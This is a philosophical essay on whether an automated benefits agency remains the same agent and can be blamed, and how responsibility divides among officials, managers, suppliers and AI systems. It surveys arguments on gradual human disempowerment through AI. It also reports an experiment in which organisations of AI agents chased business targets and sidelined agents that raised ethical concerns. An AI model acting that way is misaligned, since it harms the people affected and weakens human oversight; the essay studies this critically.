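Some things stop existing when they become a different kind of thing, as a table does when it is burnt to ash. If a group agent must have members whose judgements count, the old agent no longer exists by week 200, although a public body with the same name, budget and bank account remains.

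### Whether the goals change too

So far the replacement has affected only how the agency forms its beliefs about claimants, and its goals could stay the same. The reverse can also happen. If managers retrain the software that schedules deductions to recover as much money as possible, the agency may keep all its beliefs but start to pursue people it used to leave alone. One can detect this by keeping the facts the same and seeing what the agency does when its aims conflict, for example when its records show both that a claimant owes £2,300 and that she can't afford food.

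People seem to care more about this sort of change than about changes of staff. Diamantis describes an experiment in which participants read about a fictional school in Nazi Germany. They were more likely to call it a different school if it replaced Nazi ideology with ordinary academic subjects, but changing its administrators had no such effect.

Officials may also have kept the agency's goals in check without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a general argument of this kind:

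1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue them more effectively.
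5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for instance when economic power buys political influence.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect what happens.

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gave governments a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that runs on AI to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. Individual officials also matter, because they have some discretion in applying the law and can refuse orders. An official at the benefits agency who thinks a demand is cruel can query or delay it, and if all 300 think so, very few letters will go out. A model that only checks whether income was undeclared does not query or delay demands it is used to process.

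Human participation is a weak safeguard. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a human fraud team singled out families of foreign descent more heavily than the risk model did. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems run by people have done terrible things, but they claim that dependence on people limited the harm, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls the paper's economic argument unconvincing as stated, because some people would still own capital and earn a large income from it after wages disappeared. This would help people who own capital, but few benefit claimants do. Income also doesn't guarantee a say in how institutions run, and *Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes a future in which people are rich but have little influence.

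Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition and conflict that such changes would provoke. Borrowing an image from the historian Roland, Jedlička argues that technology may open a door, but people decide whether to go through it. The Dutch affair supports this view up to a point, since it brought down the government, but only after thousands of families had suffered.

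However, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegation may reduce people's influence if they grow dependent on AI systems and lose practical ways to contest or replace them. The benefits agency can check for this by asking whether its staff could go back to reading wage records next month. They could in week 50, but by week 300 only one official is left, who hasn't read a file for some time. This gives some support for applying Kulveit and colleagues' argument to a single agency, although they offer it as a warning about whole societies and much of it is a forecast.

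### Goals in groups of AI agents

Experiments can test part of this by comparing what a group of AI agents pursues with what one agent pursues alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks either to a single agent or to an organisation whose agents all ran on the same model but had different roles. In ten tasks, based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, a software team built a system to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

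Business goals conflicted with ethics in every task. For instance, fake news drew more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. For the consultancy, an AI grader scored each proposal on its business value and on how well it fitted the constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. For the software, Shen and colleagues measured outcomes such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

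With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also judged those proposals less ethical, giving them 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for proposals from single agents.

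The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and left them out of later emails. An organisation can thus pursue a goal more single-mindedly than the model that fills every post in it, and someone who had tested only the model would not have predicted this.

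A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, removed most of the gap in two of the three settings:

| How far organisations fell below single agents on ethics (scale 0 to 1) | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The effect depends on the model and the task, so an agency would have to test its own arrangement. Shen and colleagues had no human teams to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show that a panel of officials would have done better. They note that human organisations fail in similar ways, when information doesn't reach the right people or local incentives conflict with the common aim.

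### Promises, debts and guilt

If the agency in week 300 were a new agent, the claimant's agreement to repay £50 a month would still hold, because promises and debts can pass from one agent to another. Jansen compares a successor in title, which takes over another body's rights and liabilities, to a person's heir. Nobody can be their own heir, so the successor must be distinct from the body it succeeds, but the liabilities are still its own. The agreement would also still hold if the new system had no record of it. Jansen imagines a couple whose wedding vanishes from every memory and document moments after the ceremony, and argues that they are still married.

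Diamantis describes an "identity principle" in criminal law, which forbids punishing one person for another's crime. If a changed organisation is a new agent, it could compensate the people the old one wronged, but it would not deserve punishment for those wrongs. An organisation with a bad past would then have a motive to automate and call itself new. Diamantis observes that companies often try to reinvent themselves after a scandal, which may persuade customers but has little legal effect.

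Courts don't require strict identity. Diamantis says that when a corporation splits in two, both halves may be liable for its earlier crimes. Jansen's logic implies that they can't both be the original corporation, because they would then be identical with each other. Courts seem to decide which corporations should answer for the crime and treat them as the original for that purpose.

Perhaps, then, a group's identity consists only in such decisions. Jansen defends a view close to this. Poland disappeared as an independent state in 1795 and again in 1939, and each time it returned with a different territory, population and constitution. According to Jansen, it counts as the same Poland because the Polish wanted it to. After 1945, West Germany accepted that it was the legal successor to the Reich and regarded Nazi crimes as its moral heritage, while East Germany regarded itself as a new state.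 On this view, the benefits agency or its parliament could settle whether the automated agency is still the old one by declaring that it is or isn't.

Jansen limits this power. Two bodies cannot both be the same earlier body, and a declaration fails if others refuse to accept it, as they would if someone announced the return of an ancient kingdom and claimed its land. Claimants and courts therefore have a say in whether the agency can disown its past. A declaration can settle only some of what the long-serving official might have meant. Parliament can decide that the automated agency must honour the £50 agreement, but it cannot make it true that the officials' votes still counted in week 200.

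## Whether the organisation can still be blamed

Suppose the automated benefits agency is still the same agency, and its software sends the claimant a demand for £2,300. She owes nothing, because her employer took the wages back, and the employer's letter has been in her file for a month. No official has looked at the file. She will probably be angry with the agency, as people often are with organisations in such cases. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a class action that families of patients who had died brought in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm called nH Predict.

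People also get angry with printers, so anger at an organisation does not show that blaming it is appropriate. Blame is appropriate only if its target is fit to be held responsible. An organisation that was fit when officials read the files may no longer be fit once software processes them instead.

### Choice, judgement and control

Pettit gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice:

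- The agent is autonomous and faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The agent can judge the options, because it has the necessary understanding and access to the evidence.
- The agent has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgement.

List uses a close variant, which requires only "reasonable access" to the relevant information. An agent that partly meets a condition is partly responsible.

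Many organisations staffed by people seem to meet all three. Their compliance departments and ethics committees judge what the organisation may do and can change what it does. Pettit calls such organisations "conversable", meaning that one can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back, which one can't do with a mouse or a storm. If an adviser writes that it is unfair to take £50 a month from someone who can't afford food, the agency can consider the point and answer it.

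Automation makes little difference to the first condition. Demanding £2,300 from someone who may not owe it is a morally significant choice, whether an official or a program makes it.

The second condition requires both access to evidence and understanding. The agency has access to the evidence, because the employer's letter is in its own file. A person who leaves her post unopened can't plead ignorance of what was in it, and the same seems true of an agency that arranges for nobody to read its files. It would have a better excuse if the employer had never written. Understanding is harder to find. A program that enters "yes" or "no" for undeclared income has no view about whether a demand is fair. But the agency's understanding may be elsewhere, for example in a hardship policy that its managers wrote and still discuss.

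Control is the condition an automated organisation is most likely to fail. Suppose an ethics committee concludes that the agency should stop pursuing families who can't afford food. The agency can act on that conclusion if its staff can hold letters back or change the software. If only the supplier can change the settings, the agency will carry on despite knowing better, a little like someone acting under a compulsion. But that comparison excuses the agency too much if it could stop using the software, even if that might be expensive.

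### Whether people can still affect the decision

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, thinks that failures of this sort could become common. He expects AI agents to take over many of the jobs that engineers, managers and inspectors now do at companies like Boeing, and calls the resulting organisations mixed groups. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet may annoy its owner, but it isn't guilty of anything.
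2. AI systems, at least now and in the near future, have no such grasp.
3. A group can have one through its human members. People at Boeing can recognise that "we" were wrong to cut corners, and the company can respond by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.
4. So a mixed group can have a moral grasp too, through the people who remain in it.
5. But an agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that action.
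6. A mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.
7. So a mixed group is culpable for an action only if people played such a role in it.

Storrs-Fox treats the AI agents as members of the group, but the argument works equally well if the AI system is an extension of the organisation's mind. It depends on the fact that something without moral understanding now does work that people used to do.

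Step 5 matters most to the argument. The agency may employ many decent people in its press office and training department, but that doesn't help the claimant if they can't affect what happens to her. The step requires only that the agency *could* have brought its moral grasp to bear. If an official was free to stop the letter but approved it without paying attention, the agency is still culpable. A high deference rate is therefore not an excuse in itself.

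Moral grasp also has to bear on the action, but it doesn't have to settle every fact behind the action. An AI system could decide in every case whether a claimant had undeclared income, while an official who knows the claimant's circumstances decides whether to demand the money. That agency would get most of its judgements from AI and still be as open to blame as the old one.

It is less clear what counts as an "appropriate role". Three ways of sending the same letter show the difficulty.

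| Who decides to send the demand | Could a person have stopped this letter? | Could a person have changed the policy behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| An official, once the system has found undeclared income | yes | yes |
| Software, under rules that managers review every month | no | yes |
| Software, under settings that only the supplier can change | no | only by giving up the software |

Of three possible conditions for culpability, the most plausible seems to be that the people who set the policy could have foreseen cases of this kind and provided for them. The second agency is then culpable if its managers could have foreseen that letters from employers would go unread. A stricter condition, that someone could have stopped the particular letter, would make only the first agency culpable. This would excuse too much, because banks have long used ordinary computers to charge overdraft fees without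 anyone looking at the customer, and it would be odd if a bank could never be culpable for charging an unfair fee. A looser condition, that someone could have changed the policy, would make nearly every organisation culpable for everything its software does, because someone can always switch it off.

The Dutch tax administration would still be to blame on any of these readings, because its officials could clear the families that the risk model selected, and other staff had made nationality one of the model's inputs.

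Storrs-Fox promised to explain in a later post which roles people need to fill. In July 2025 he gave a talk called "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" at an Institute for Ethics in AI workshop. An undated page on his website lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review, so the fuller account may not have been published yet.

### Blaming the human members as a group

Storrs-Fox argues that in many cases the people in a mixed group are not themselves a group agent, so we cannot avoid the problem by blaming them as a group instead. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, are probably not a group agent, because they have no goals of their own and do nothing together except as part of the company. If AI agents took over every right-handed employee's job, the left-handed employees would be the only people left, but it is hard to see how that would make them a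 group agent.

This seems right about the benefits agency's officials. If one official judges whether amounts are material, another answers the telephone and a third maintains the printers, only the agency's procedure connects their work. The agency's management board, however, meets, votes, keeps minutes and has a budget, so it may well be a group agent with only human members. We can blame the board for what it did, such as buying the system or ignoring complaints. But the agency, not the board, demanded £2,300 from the claimant, so blaming the board for buying the system leaves open whether anyone is to blame for the demand.

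Storrs-Fox argues against just blaming each person separately, because each person's share of the blame may be very small. In the British infected blood scandal, for example, the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products through the failings of many doctors, managers and politicians.

### Engineered values

Some philosophers think the agency could never be blamed, even when three officials read every file. Hakli and Mäkelä say in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that the standard view holds normal adults morally responsible for what they do, but not animals, robots or collectives. On this view, using AI doesn't change whether the agency can be blamed.

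Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue against holding hybrids of people and machines responsible. They start with robots and use the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, on which it matters how an agent came to be as it is. Suppose two officials are equally harsh, one after twenty years of dealing with claimants and the other because someone tampered with her brain overnight. They have the same abilities and make the same decisions, but many people would excuse the second. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like the second official because they are engineered. On their view, even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. They argue that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either, so they reject the proposal that artificial agents carry some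 of the responsibility for what a hybrid group does.

This may well show that an AI system can't share the blame. But the claimant wants to blame the agency, and an organisation's blame needn't be the sum of the shares its parts can bear. Nobody thought the old agency less culpable because it relied on filing cabinets, which can't be responsible for anything. To excuse the organisation, one would also have to show that the engineered part takes away the organisation's own autonomy.

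*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) compares two ways that X, who wants Z to suffer, could get Y to hurt Z. In the first, X secretly arranges things so that Y can choose only between ways of hurting Z. Y may still be responsible, because he may genuinely want to do what he picks. In the second, X plants the beliefs and desires that lead Y to hurt Z. Y is then not responsible, even though he does exactly what he wants. Courtenage argues that designers do something like this to machines, since they determine what a machine seeks and how it chooses.

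Founders do this to companies as well, by giving them purposes, policies and voting rules. That would excuse companies too, but Courtenage makes an exception because a company's choices supervene on those of its human members, so the company inherits their freedom.

The exception fails in the cases at issue. When an AI system decides whether income was undeclared, the agency's judgement can change while its officials' attitudes stay the same, as the two versions of the claimant's file showed. If organisations are responsible only because their choices rest on people's choices, the agency is not responsible for a decision that rests on the system's choice. This conclusion is close to Storrs-Fox's, though the argument for it is different.

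However, the comparison between design and manipulation may also count against human free will, since nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. *Can AI systems have free will?* points out that free will would be impossible if it required control over everything that had shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs. A defender of the comparison could answer that people can reconsider what their parents taught them. But then the test is whether an agent can revise its values, and some future AI system might pass it. Courtenage similarly concedes that a machine with a very abstract design might be free enough to be responsible.

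### Whether blame requires feeling

Stephanie Collins, whose view Courtenage discusses, thinks that a sophisticated machine might meet all of Pettit's conditions and still not be blameworthy, because it can't *feel* that it has done wrong. Collins calls this missing capacity moral self-awareness. An organisation has no feelings apart from those of its members, but it can acquire the capacity from them. A member's feeling counts as the organisation's when she has it as part of her role and from the organisation's point of view. For example, the agency is aware of its wrong if the official who handles complaints reads the claimant's letter and realises with dismay that "we should never have sent this", but not if she is merely embarrassed at dinner to admit where she works.

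Collins and Storrs-Fox both trace an organisation's fitness for blame to its people, but they differ on what those people must be able to do. Collins's extra condition may be met if somebody in the right role can recognise the wrong, perhaps months later. Storrs-Fox requires people who could have affected the action itself. An agency that automated everything except its complaints office could therefore satisfy Collins's extra condition and fail Storrs-Fox's. It might still not be blameworthy on Collins's view, which also requires an organisation to have control over what it does.

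Courtenage objects that consciousness is neither sufficient nor necessary for responsibility. Young children and people with dementia are conscious, and we usually don't hold them responsible. We do blame and boycott companies, though we know a company isn't conscious. The first point doesn't count against Collins's view, which is only that feeling is necessary. The second is weaker than it looks, because Collins can reply that we are right to blame companies because there are people in them.

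The fact that people blame an organisation is not reliable evidence that it is fit to be blamed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which participants blamed a human, a group agent and an AI-driven robot to a fairly similar degree. If being blamed showed that a company is fit to be blamed, it would show the same about a robot.

Other philosophers, such as Piovarchy in *Attributionist group agent responsibility*, defend the view that a group can be blameworthy even if it has no emotional responses. Attributionists hold, roughly, that blame is a response to what someone's conduct reveals about their attitudes to other people. If the agency keeps sending out unchecked demands after being told that some are wrong, it treats the recipients as if they weren't worth the effort of checking, whether or not anyone at the agency feels bad about it.

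### AI systems as moral agents

All the arguments that look for human members assume that the AI system can't supply moral understanding itself. List disagrees, at least in principle, arguing that if a group of people can be a moral agent because of how it is organised, then electronic hardware doesn't prevent an AI system from being one. One objection is that organisations respond to moral reasons only because some of their members do, and an AI system has no such members. List answers that what matters is whether the whole system responds to moral reasons, and that different mechanisms could make it do so.

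List describes two ways to build morality into an AI system. Engineers can program moral constraints into it, which makes its behaviour easier to verify in advance, but nobody has written a complete set of moral rules. Or they can train it on a large collection of moral decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgement but makes it harder to check. When List wrote in 2021, existing systems did not yet meet the conditions for responsibility.

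Moral agency requires an agent to respond appropriately to its own moral judgements as well as to make them. Language models can now discuss at length whether it is fair to demand repayment from someone in hardship, but that doesn't show that a system will withhold an unfair demand. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with organisations made up of AI agents, some agents raised ethical concerns by email and the other agents carried on without them. So one would have to test how the organisation as a whole acts when its moral judgement conflicts with its targets.

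If some AI systems pass such tests, step 2 of Storrs-Fox's argument will be false of them. The agency could then be culpable for a letter that no person had any part in, provided the system that sent it could consider whether the demand was fair and decide against it. This would not apply to an agency that uses a yes-or-no classifier.

Schmitz and Bryson think no digital system can qualify as a moral agent. They argue that such systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with large corporations, for anyone to persuade or deter them, so a bureaucracy must allocate all responsibility to people. Their point about impermanence has some force. If the claimant's adviser persuades a model that late reports should count as declarations, and the supplier replaces the model the next day, the persuasion is wasted. But officials leave too, and the agency copes by writing down what it has accepted.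 It could also record what its models accept, so impermanence is a stronger objection to treating the model as a moral agent than to treating the agency as one.

### Holding human-machine collectives responsible because it is useful

Conradie, Kempt and colleagues (2025), in *Collectives in cases of human-machine interaction*, start from a practical problem rather than searching for a moral grasp. As people work more closely with autonomous technology, blaming individuals accounts for less and less of what goes wrong. Conradie and colleagues therefore propose changing the concept of collective responsibility so that, when a person and a machine interact deeply enough, we may treat them as a single collective and hold it responsible. We then don't have to single out a person or hold the machine responsible, and the machine doesn't have to be an agent.

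List warns against arguing in this way. If a hurricane causes enormous damage and hardly anyone is to blame, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is. Conradie and colleagues could reply that they are proposing a better practice, which we should judge by its results. But an official and a model, unlike the agency, have no joint bank account or spokesperson, so it is unclear what holding the two of them responsible would achieve. An official who questions the model, corrects it and learns from it may interact with it deeply enough to meet Conradie and colleagues' condition. But the condition excludes the case that most needs an answer, in which software sends letters overnight and interacts with hardly anybody.

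A more promising view is that there is more than one kind of responsible group. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, argues that most philosophers recognise only "fully-formed" groups, whose capacities mirror those of a rational and morally competent person. Yet we also resent "aberrant" groups, which lack one or more of those capacities. The automated agency might be one. But to show that this resentment is appropriate and not just common, we would have to explain how an aberrant group differs from the robot in the experiment. One difference is that the agency had moral understanding and chose to arrange its work so that this understanding no longer influenced its decisions.

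### Choosing to decide this way

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him for the crash because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. An agent who lacks knowledge or control when the harm occurs can still be responsible for it because of an earlier choice, made when they had both.

Tracing fits the benefits agency well. When its managers decided whether to let software send demands, they faced a morally significant choice, had time to think and were free to say no. They didn't need to know anything about this claimant. Suppose their tests showed that 30 of every 1,000 demands would go to people who owed nothing, and that an official who read each file would catch 20 of those at a cost of £15 a file. For every 1,000 files, the agency could then have spent £15,000 to spare 20 people a wrong demand, or £750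 per person. Perhaps it could defend saving that money if the money went to other claimants. But it can certainly be asked to defend the choice, and can be blamed if it never made the calculation.

The agency also makes this choice again every month that it keeps the system. If 200 people win appeals because nobody had read their employers' letters, the agency can no longer say that it didn't know, and it can be blamed for keeping the system even if its original decision was innocent.

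But tracing has limits. Suppose the agency tested the system properly, and then the supplier updated it without notice, so that it stopped recognising letters from employers. Nobody at the agency could reasonably have foreseen the first wrong demands, and it seems no more culpable for them than a driver whose brakes fail the day after a careful inspection. The agency that replaced one official's vote a week for 300 weeks may never have made a decision to which the harm can be traced. The managers approved each small step, and no one proposed that people should stop reading the files. We could still blame that agency for never asking where the steps were leading. This is a failure of attention more than a bad decision, and an attributionist can easily count it against the agency.

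The claimant may also feel that blaming the agency for its choice of procedure misses the point. She was wronged by a letter, and an apology for a purchasing decision made three years earlier would be a strange reply to her complaint. The agency is to blame for the letter itself only if the letter was the agency's own act.

*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) suggests how an organisation could still be blamed. It examines cases in which a proxy acts for a principal, as when an estate agent sells a house for a landlord. The landlord is the author of the sale because the landlord authorised it and the estate agent kept within that authority. Principals can authorise only what they are entitled to do themselves, so nobody can authorise a murder. A principal also isn't automatically the author of what a proxy does beyond its authority. Both parties can be responsible, since each expects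 to benefit from the arrangement and accepts its risks.

Garcia-Godinez insists that a proxy is an autonomous agent that accepts its role, and is more than an instrument. On this account, a yes-or-no classifier is not the agency's proxy, because it does not accept a role. A more capable system might count as an agent, but the philosopher Seumas Miller doubts that robots can occupy institutional roles in any deep sense. Such roles carry rights and duties and put their holders under an institution's authority, whereas a robot is subject only to causal control. An outside company that decides cases under contract could be a proxy, because it is an organisation that can accept the job, but a supplier that only sells the agency a model has not agreed to decide anything about claimants.

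If the system isn't a proxy, it is an instrument, and that makes the agency's position worse. A principal can sometimes say that its proxy exceeded its authority, but it can't say that of an instrument. Someone who sets a trap in a garden injures whoever steps in it, even if he is asleep at the time and doesn't know who it will be. Likewise, an agency that sets up software to send demands overnight sends them itself. Sending them doesn't by itself make the agency culpable, just as the man may not be culpable if the trap looked harmless when he set it or if someone else moved it. But if the agency could have foreseen that people who owed nothing would receive its demands, and could reasonably have prevented it, the claimant can blame it for the letter as well as for the procedure.

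## What happens to the responsibility of the people inside

Even if the claimant can blame the agency for its £2,300 demand, she may also want to know whether someone there should have stopped it. When three officials read her file and voted, she could have named them. Now the people involved might include a manager who bought the system, an analyst who set it up, an official who is supposed to oversee it and an engineer at the supplier, and each may have done only a little.

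### Gaps and diffusion

List takes a definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap when all of the following hold:

- a "merely minimal agent", which can act but doesn't count as responsible for its actions, does something;
- nobody else is fully responsible for it;
- a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

A flood leaves no responsibility gap, because a flood isn't an agent. List's example of a gap is the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, and it didn't treat the company as a responsible agent either. Holding the company responsible might have closed the gap, but it would not have made any director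 or sailor more responsible.

If the benefits agency is to blame for the letter, there is no responsibility gap on Himmelreich's definition, even if no official is to blame. Much of the formal work on collective decisions instead uses "gap" for an outcome for which no *individual* is responsible. That sense is more useful when asking about the people inside.

Diffusion of responsibility is the opposite of a responsibility gap: several people are each responsible for the same outcome. Each can point to the others, and each may do nothing in the hope that someone else will act, although Jiang and Naumov (2025) note in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that having more people to blame may look like a blessing. A claimant who telephones the agency may not be able to tell diffusion from a gap, because in both cases everyone refers her to somebody else.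 With diffusion, however, each person she speaks to could have stopped the letter.

### Enacting, authorising and designing

According to List, members of an organisation are responsible for what it does only to the extent that they played one of three roles. People's responsibility for what an AI system does works in much the same way.

| Role | In an organisation | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
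| Enacting | A manager, official or representative who acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion | An operator who does the same |
| Authorising | A director, board member, owner or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
| Designing | A founder, policy maker or institutional designer | A creator, manufacturer, software designer or policy maker |

An embedded system can weaken all three links between a person and a decision. An official enacts a wrong demand, in List's sense, only if she knows what she is doing. If she approves 200 demands a day from one-page summaries, she knows that she is demanding money but may not know that a particular claimant owes nothing. If software sends the demands overnight, nobody enacts them.

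Responsibility for authorising is less affected, because somebody has to sign the contract, even if that person approved only an error rate and not the finding about a particular claimant.

Whoever designed the old handbook decided whether a late report counted as undeclared income, and others could ask that person why. Many people help design a learned model. The supplier trained it for many customers, an analyst at the agency wrote the prompt, and former officials made the decisions it learned from. The model may treat late reports as undeclared income even though none of these people ever considered the question.

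List concludes that people's shares of responsibility may add up to less than one person would have borne for doing the same thing alone. They still bear some responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do, and so can't be responsible for it. List doubts that unpredictability is enough of an excuse, and this seems right, because someone who knows that a system is unpredictable has a reason to check its demands before they go out.

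### Who could have stopped the letter

Jiang and Naumov make the question precise enough to calculate an answer. They start from the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise, which Harry Frankfurt formulated and criticised in 1969. In their model, people act once each, in a fixed order, and know what those before them did. Under their strict reading of the principle, someone is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and, when their turn came, they had an action that would have prevented it *whatever anyone did afterwards*.

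Suppose the agency's software drafts a wrong demand, which goes out unless officials cancel it. Official B looks at it first, then official C.

| Who can cancel the demand | What they do | Who is responsible for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | B lets it stand | B |
| Either B or C | Both let it stand | B and C (diffusion) |
| B and C, only if both agree | B agrees to cancel, C lets it stand | C |
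| B and C, only if both agree | B lets it stand | nobody (gap) |

In the last row, B could not have guaranteed that the letter would be cancelled, because C might have refused. Once B had declined, C could do nothing. Jiang and Naumov find the same structure in American clemency decisions. In many states a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree, and the board decides first. If the board refuses and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed a different result.

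It is odd that B escapes responsibility by saying no. Jiang and Naumov mention another sense of responsibility, "seeing to it", on which B is responsible because declining made the letter certain. Their *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) also holds B responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which it calls second-order responsibility. Had B agreed to cancel, C could have stopped the letter and would have been responsible if it still went out. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the organisers assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If they assigned nobody, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, nobody is second-order responsible either.

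Jiang and Naumov prove that this search always ends. If *n* people each act once, in turn, someone is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. But the proof treats an agent as anything that makes a choice. If a classifier takes B's place and declines to cancel, C is powerless and the classifier has second-order responsibility. To reach a person, one has to go back to the manager who gave the classifier a veto when she could have given C sole power to cancel. Jiang and Naumov say that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

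As well as wrongly demanding payment, the agency can wrongly cancel a debt that someone owes. If either official can cancel and B does so wrongly, nobody could have guaranteed that the debt would stand, so there is a gap. If both must agree and they cancel wrongly, each could have prevented it, so there is diffusion. Each rule therefore produces a gap for one kind of mistake and diffusion for the other.

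This is an instance of a general result. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that if everyone can see the earlier choices, every possible outcome has someone responsible for it only under an "elected dictatorship", in which each case reaches a point where one person can settle it either way. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) finds that avoiding diffusion also requires an elected dictatorship. The person with the deciding choice can differ from case to case, so an agency that gives each file to a named official with the final say has an elected dictatorship.

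Diffusion of responsibility may also be desirable. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) define oversight as having at least *k* agents responsible for every harmful outcome. They recommend it for teams of AI agents because one unreliable or rogue agent can't then cause harm alone. They prove that if any way of dividing up the decisions achieves this, *k* agents are enough. Naumov is an author of both papers, and the difference between them depends on whether the second checker really checks. If B and C each miss 20% of wrong demands, independently, only 4% get past both. If each relies on the other and misses half, 25% get through, more than the 20% that one careful official would miss.

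### What people knew

So far the calculation has covered what people had the power to do. That can be very different from what they are to blame for, as a story from Jiang and Naumov shows. Naumov's uncle, trying to obey the law, braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, whatever its driver did. Only the uncle could have guaranteed no collision, by driving on, so on their definition he is responsible and the lorry driver isn't.

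An official who can cancel any demand, but can't tell which ones are wrong, is in a similar position. If 30 of every 1,000 demands are wrong, she is formally responsible for all 30, because she could have cancelled each one. But if she has no time to open the files, she can stop all 30 only by cancelling the other 970 as well. It would be unfair to blame her for not doing that.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a more forgiving definition. A person is responsible for an outcome if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A bank teller who could stop a robbery only by risking his life had no reasonable alternative. By this definition, B is responsible for the letter that B and C could only cancel together, because B's refusal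 helped to cause it and agreeing would not have.

Their account still allows gaps that come from what people believe. They call it an epistemic void when everyone has a false but justified belief that leads them to rule out the danger. For example, the manager believes that officials open the files, the officials believe that the model has read every letter, and the supplier believes that the agency tests each update. If each had good grounds, perhaps because someone had told them so, then nobody is to blame when the employer's letter goes unread. Braham and van Hees think such voids are unlikely in committees but are less confident about other settings. Voids seem more likely in an agency with several automated checks, since each check gives people a reason to worry less about the others.

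*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about responsibility in groups of people and AI agents. One condition is that individual shares of responsibility must add up to the whole, and another ties responsibility to what those involved could know. These conditions can conflict. If what three people could have known justifies shares of at most 20%, 30% and 30%, then 20% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The impossibility disappears if it is enough that the *group* caused the outcome, but then the theorem no longer determines which individual should answer for it.

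### Responsibility in pieces

Several people can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. In their example, a hiring committee is choosing between Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, who works on econometrics. Ben and Charlie are men. The vote is tied, and the chair picks Ben. Someone who voted for Alice is partly responsible for hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man. The reverse is true of someone who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

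Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure that never leaves a gap in responsibility or fragments it must be a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome, whatever the others do. Any procedure that gives no one this power will therefore sometimes produce a gap or fragmentation. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it covers features of an outcome that may not matter to anyone, though the proof doesn't need all of them.

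Given the choice, Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation, and the claimant probably should too. She might learn that an analyst set the threshold that made £2,300 material, that a manager decided to start deductions before any appeal, and that an official ignored her telephone call. None of them is responsible for everything that happened to her, but she can ask each of them about their part. Someone then has to decide how much each part matters, though, and those who want to avoid blame can dispute the answer.

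### Whom people blame

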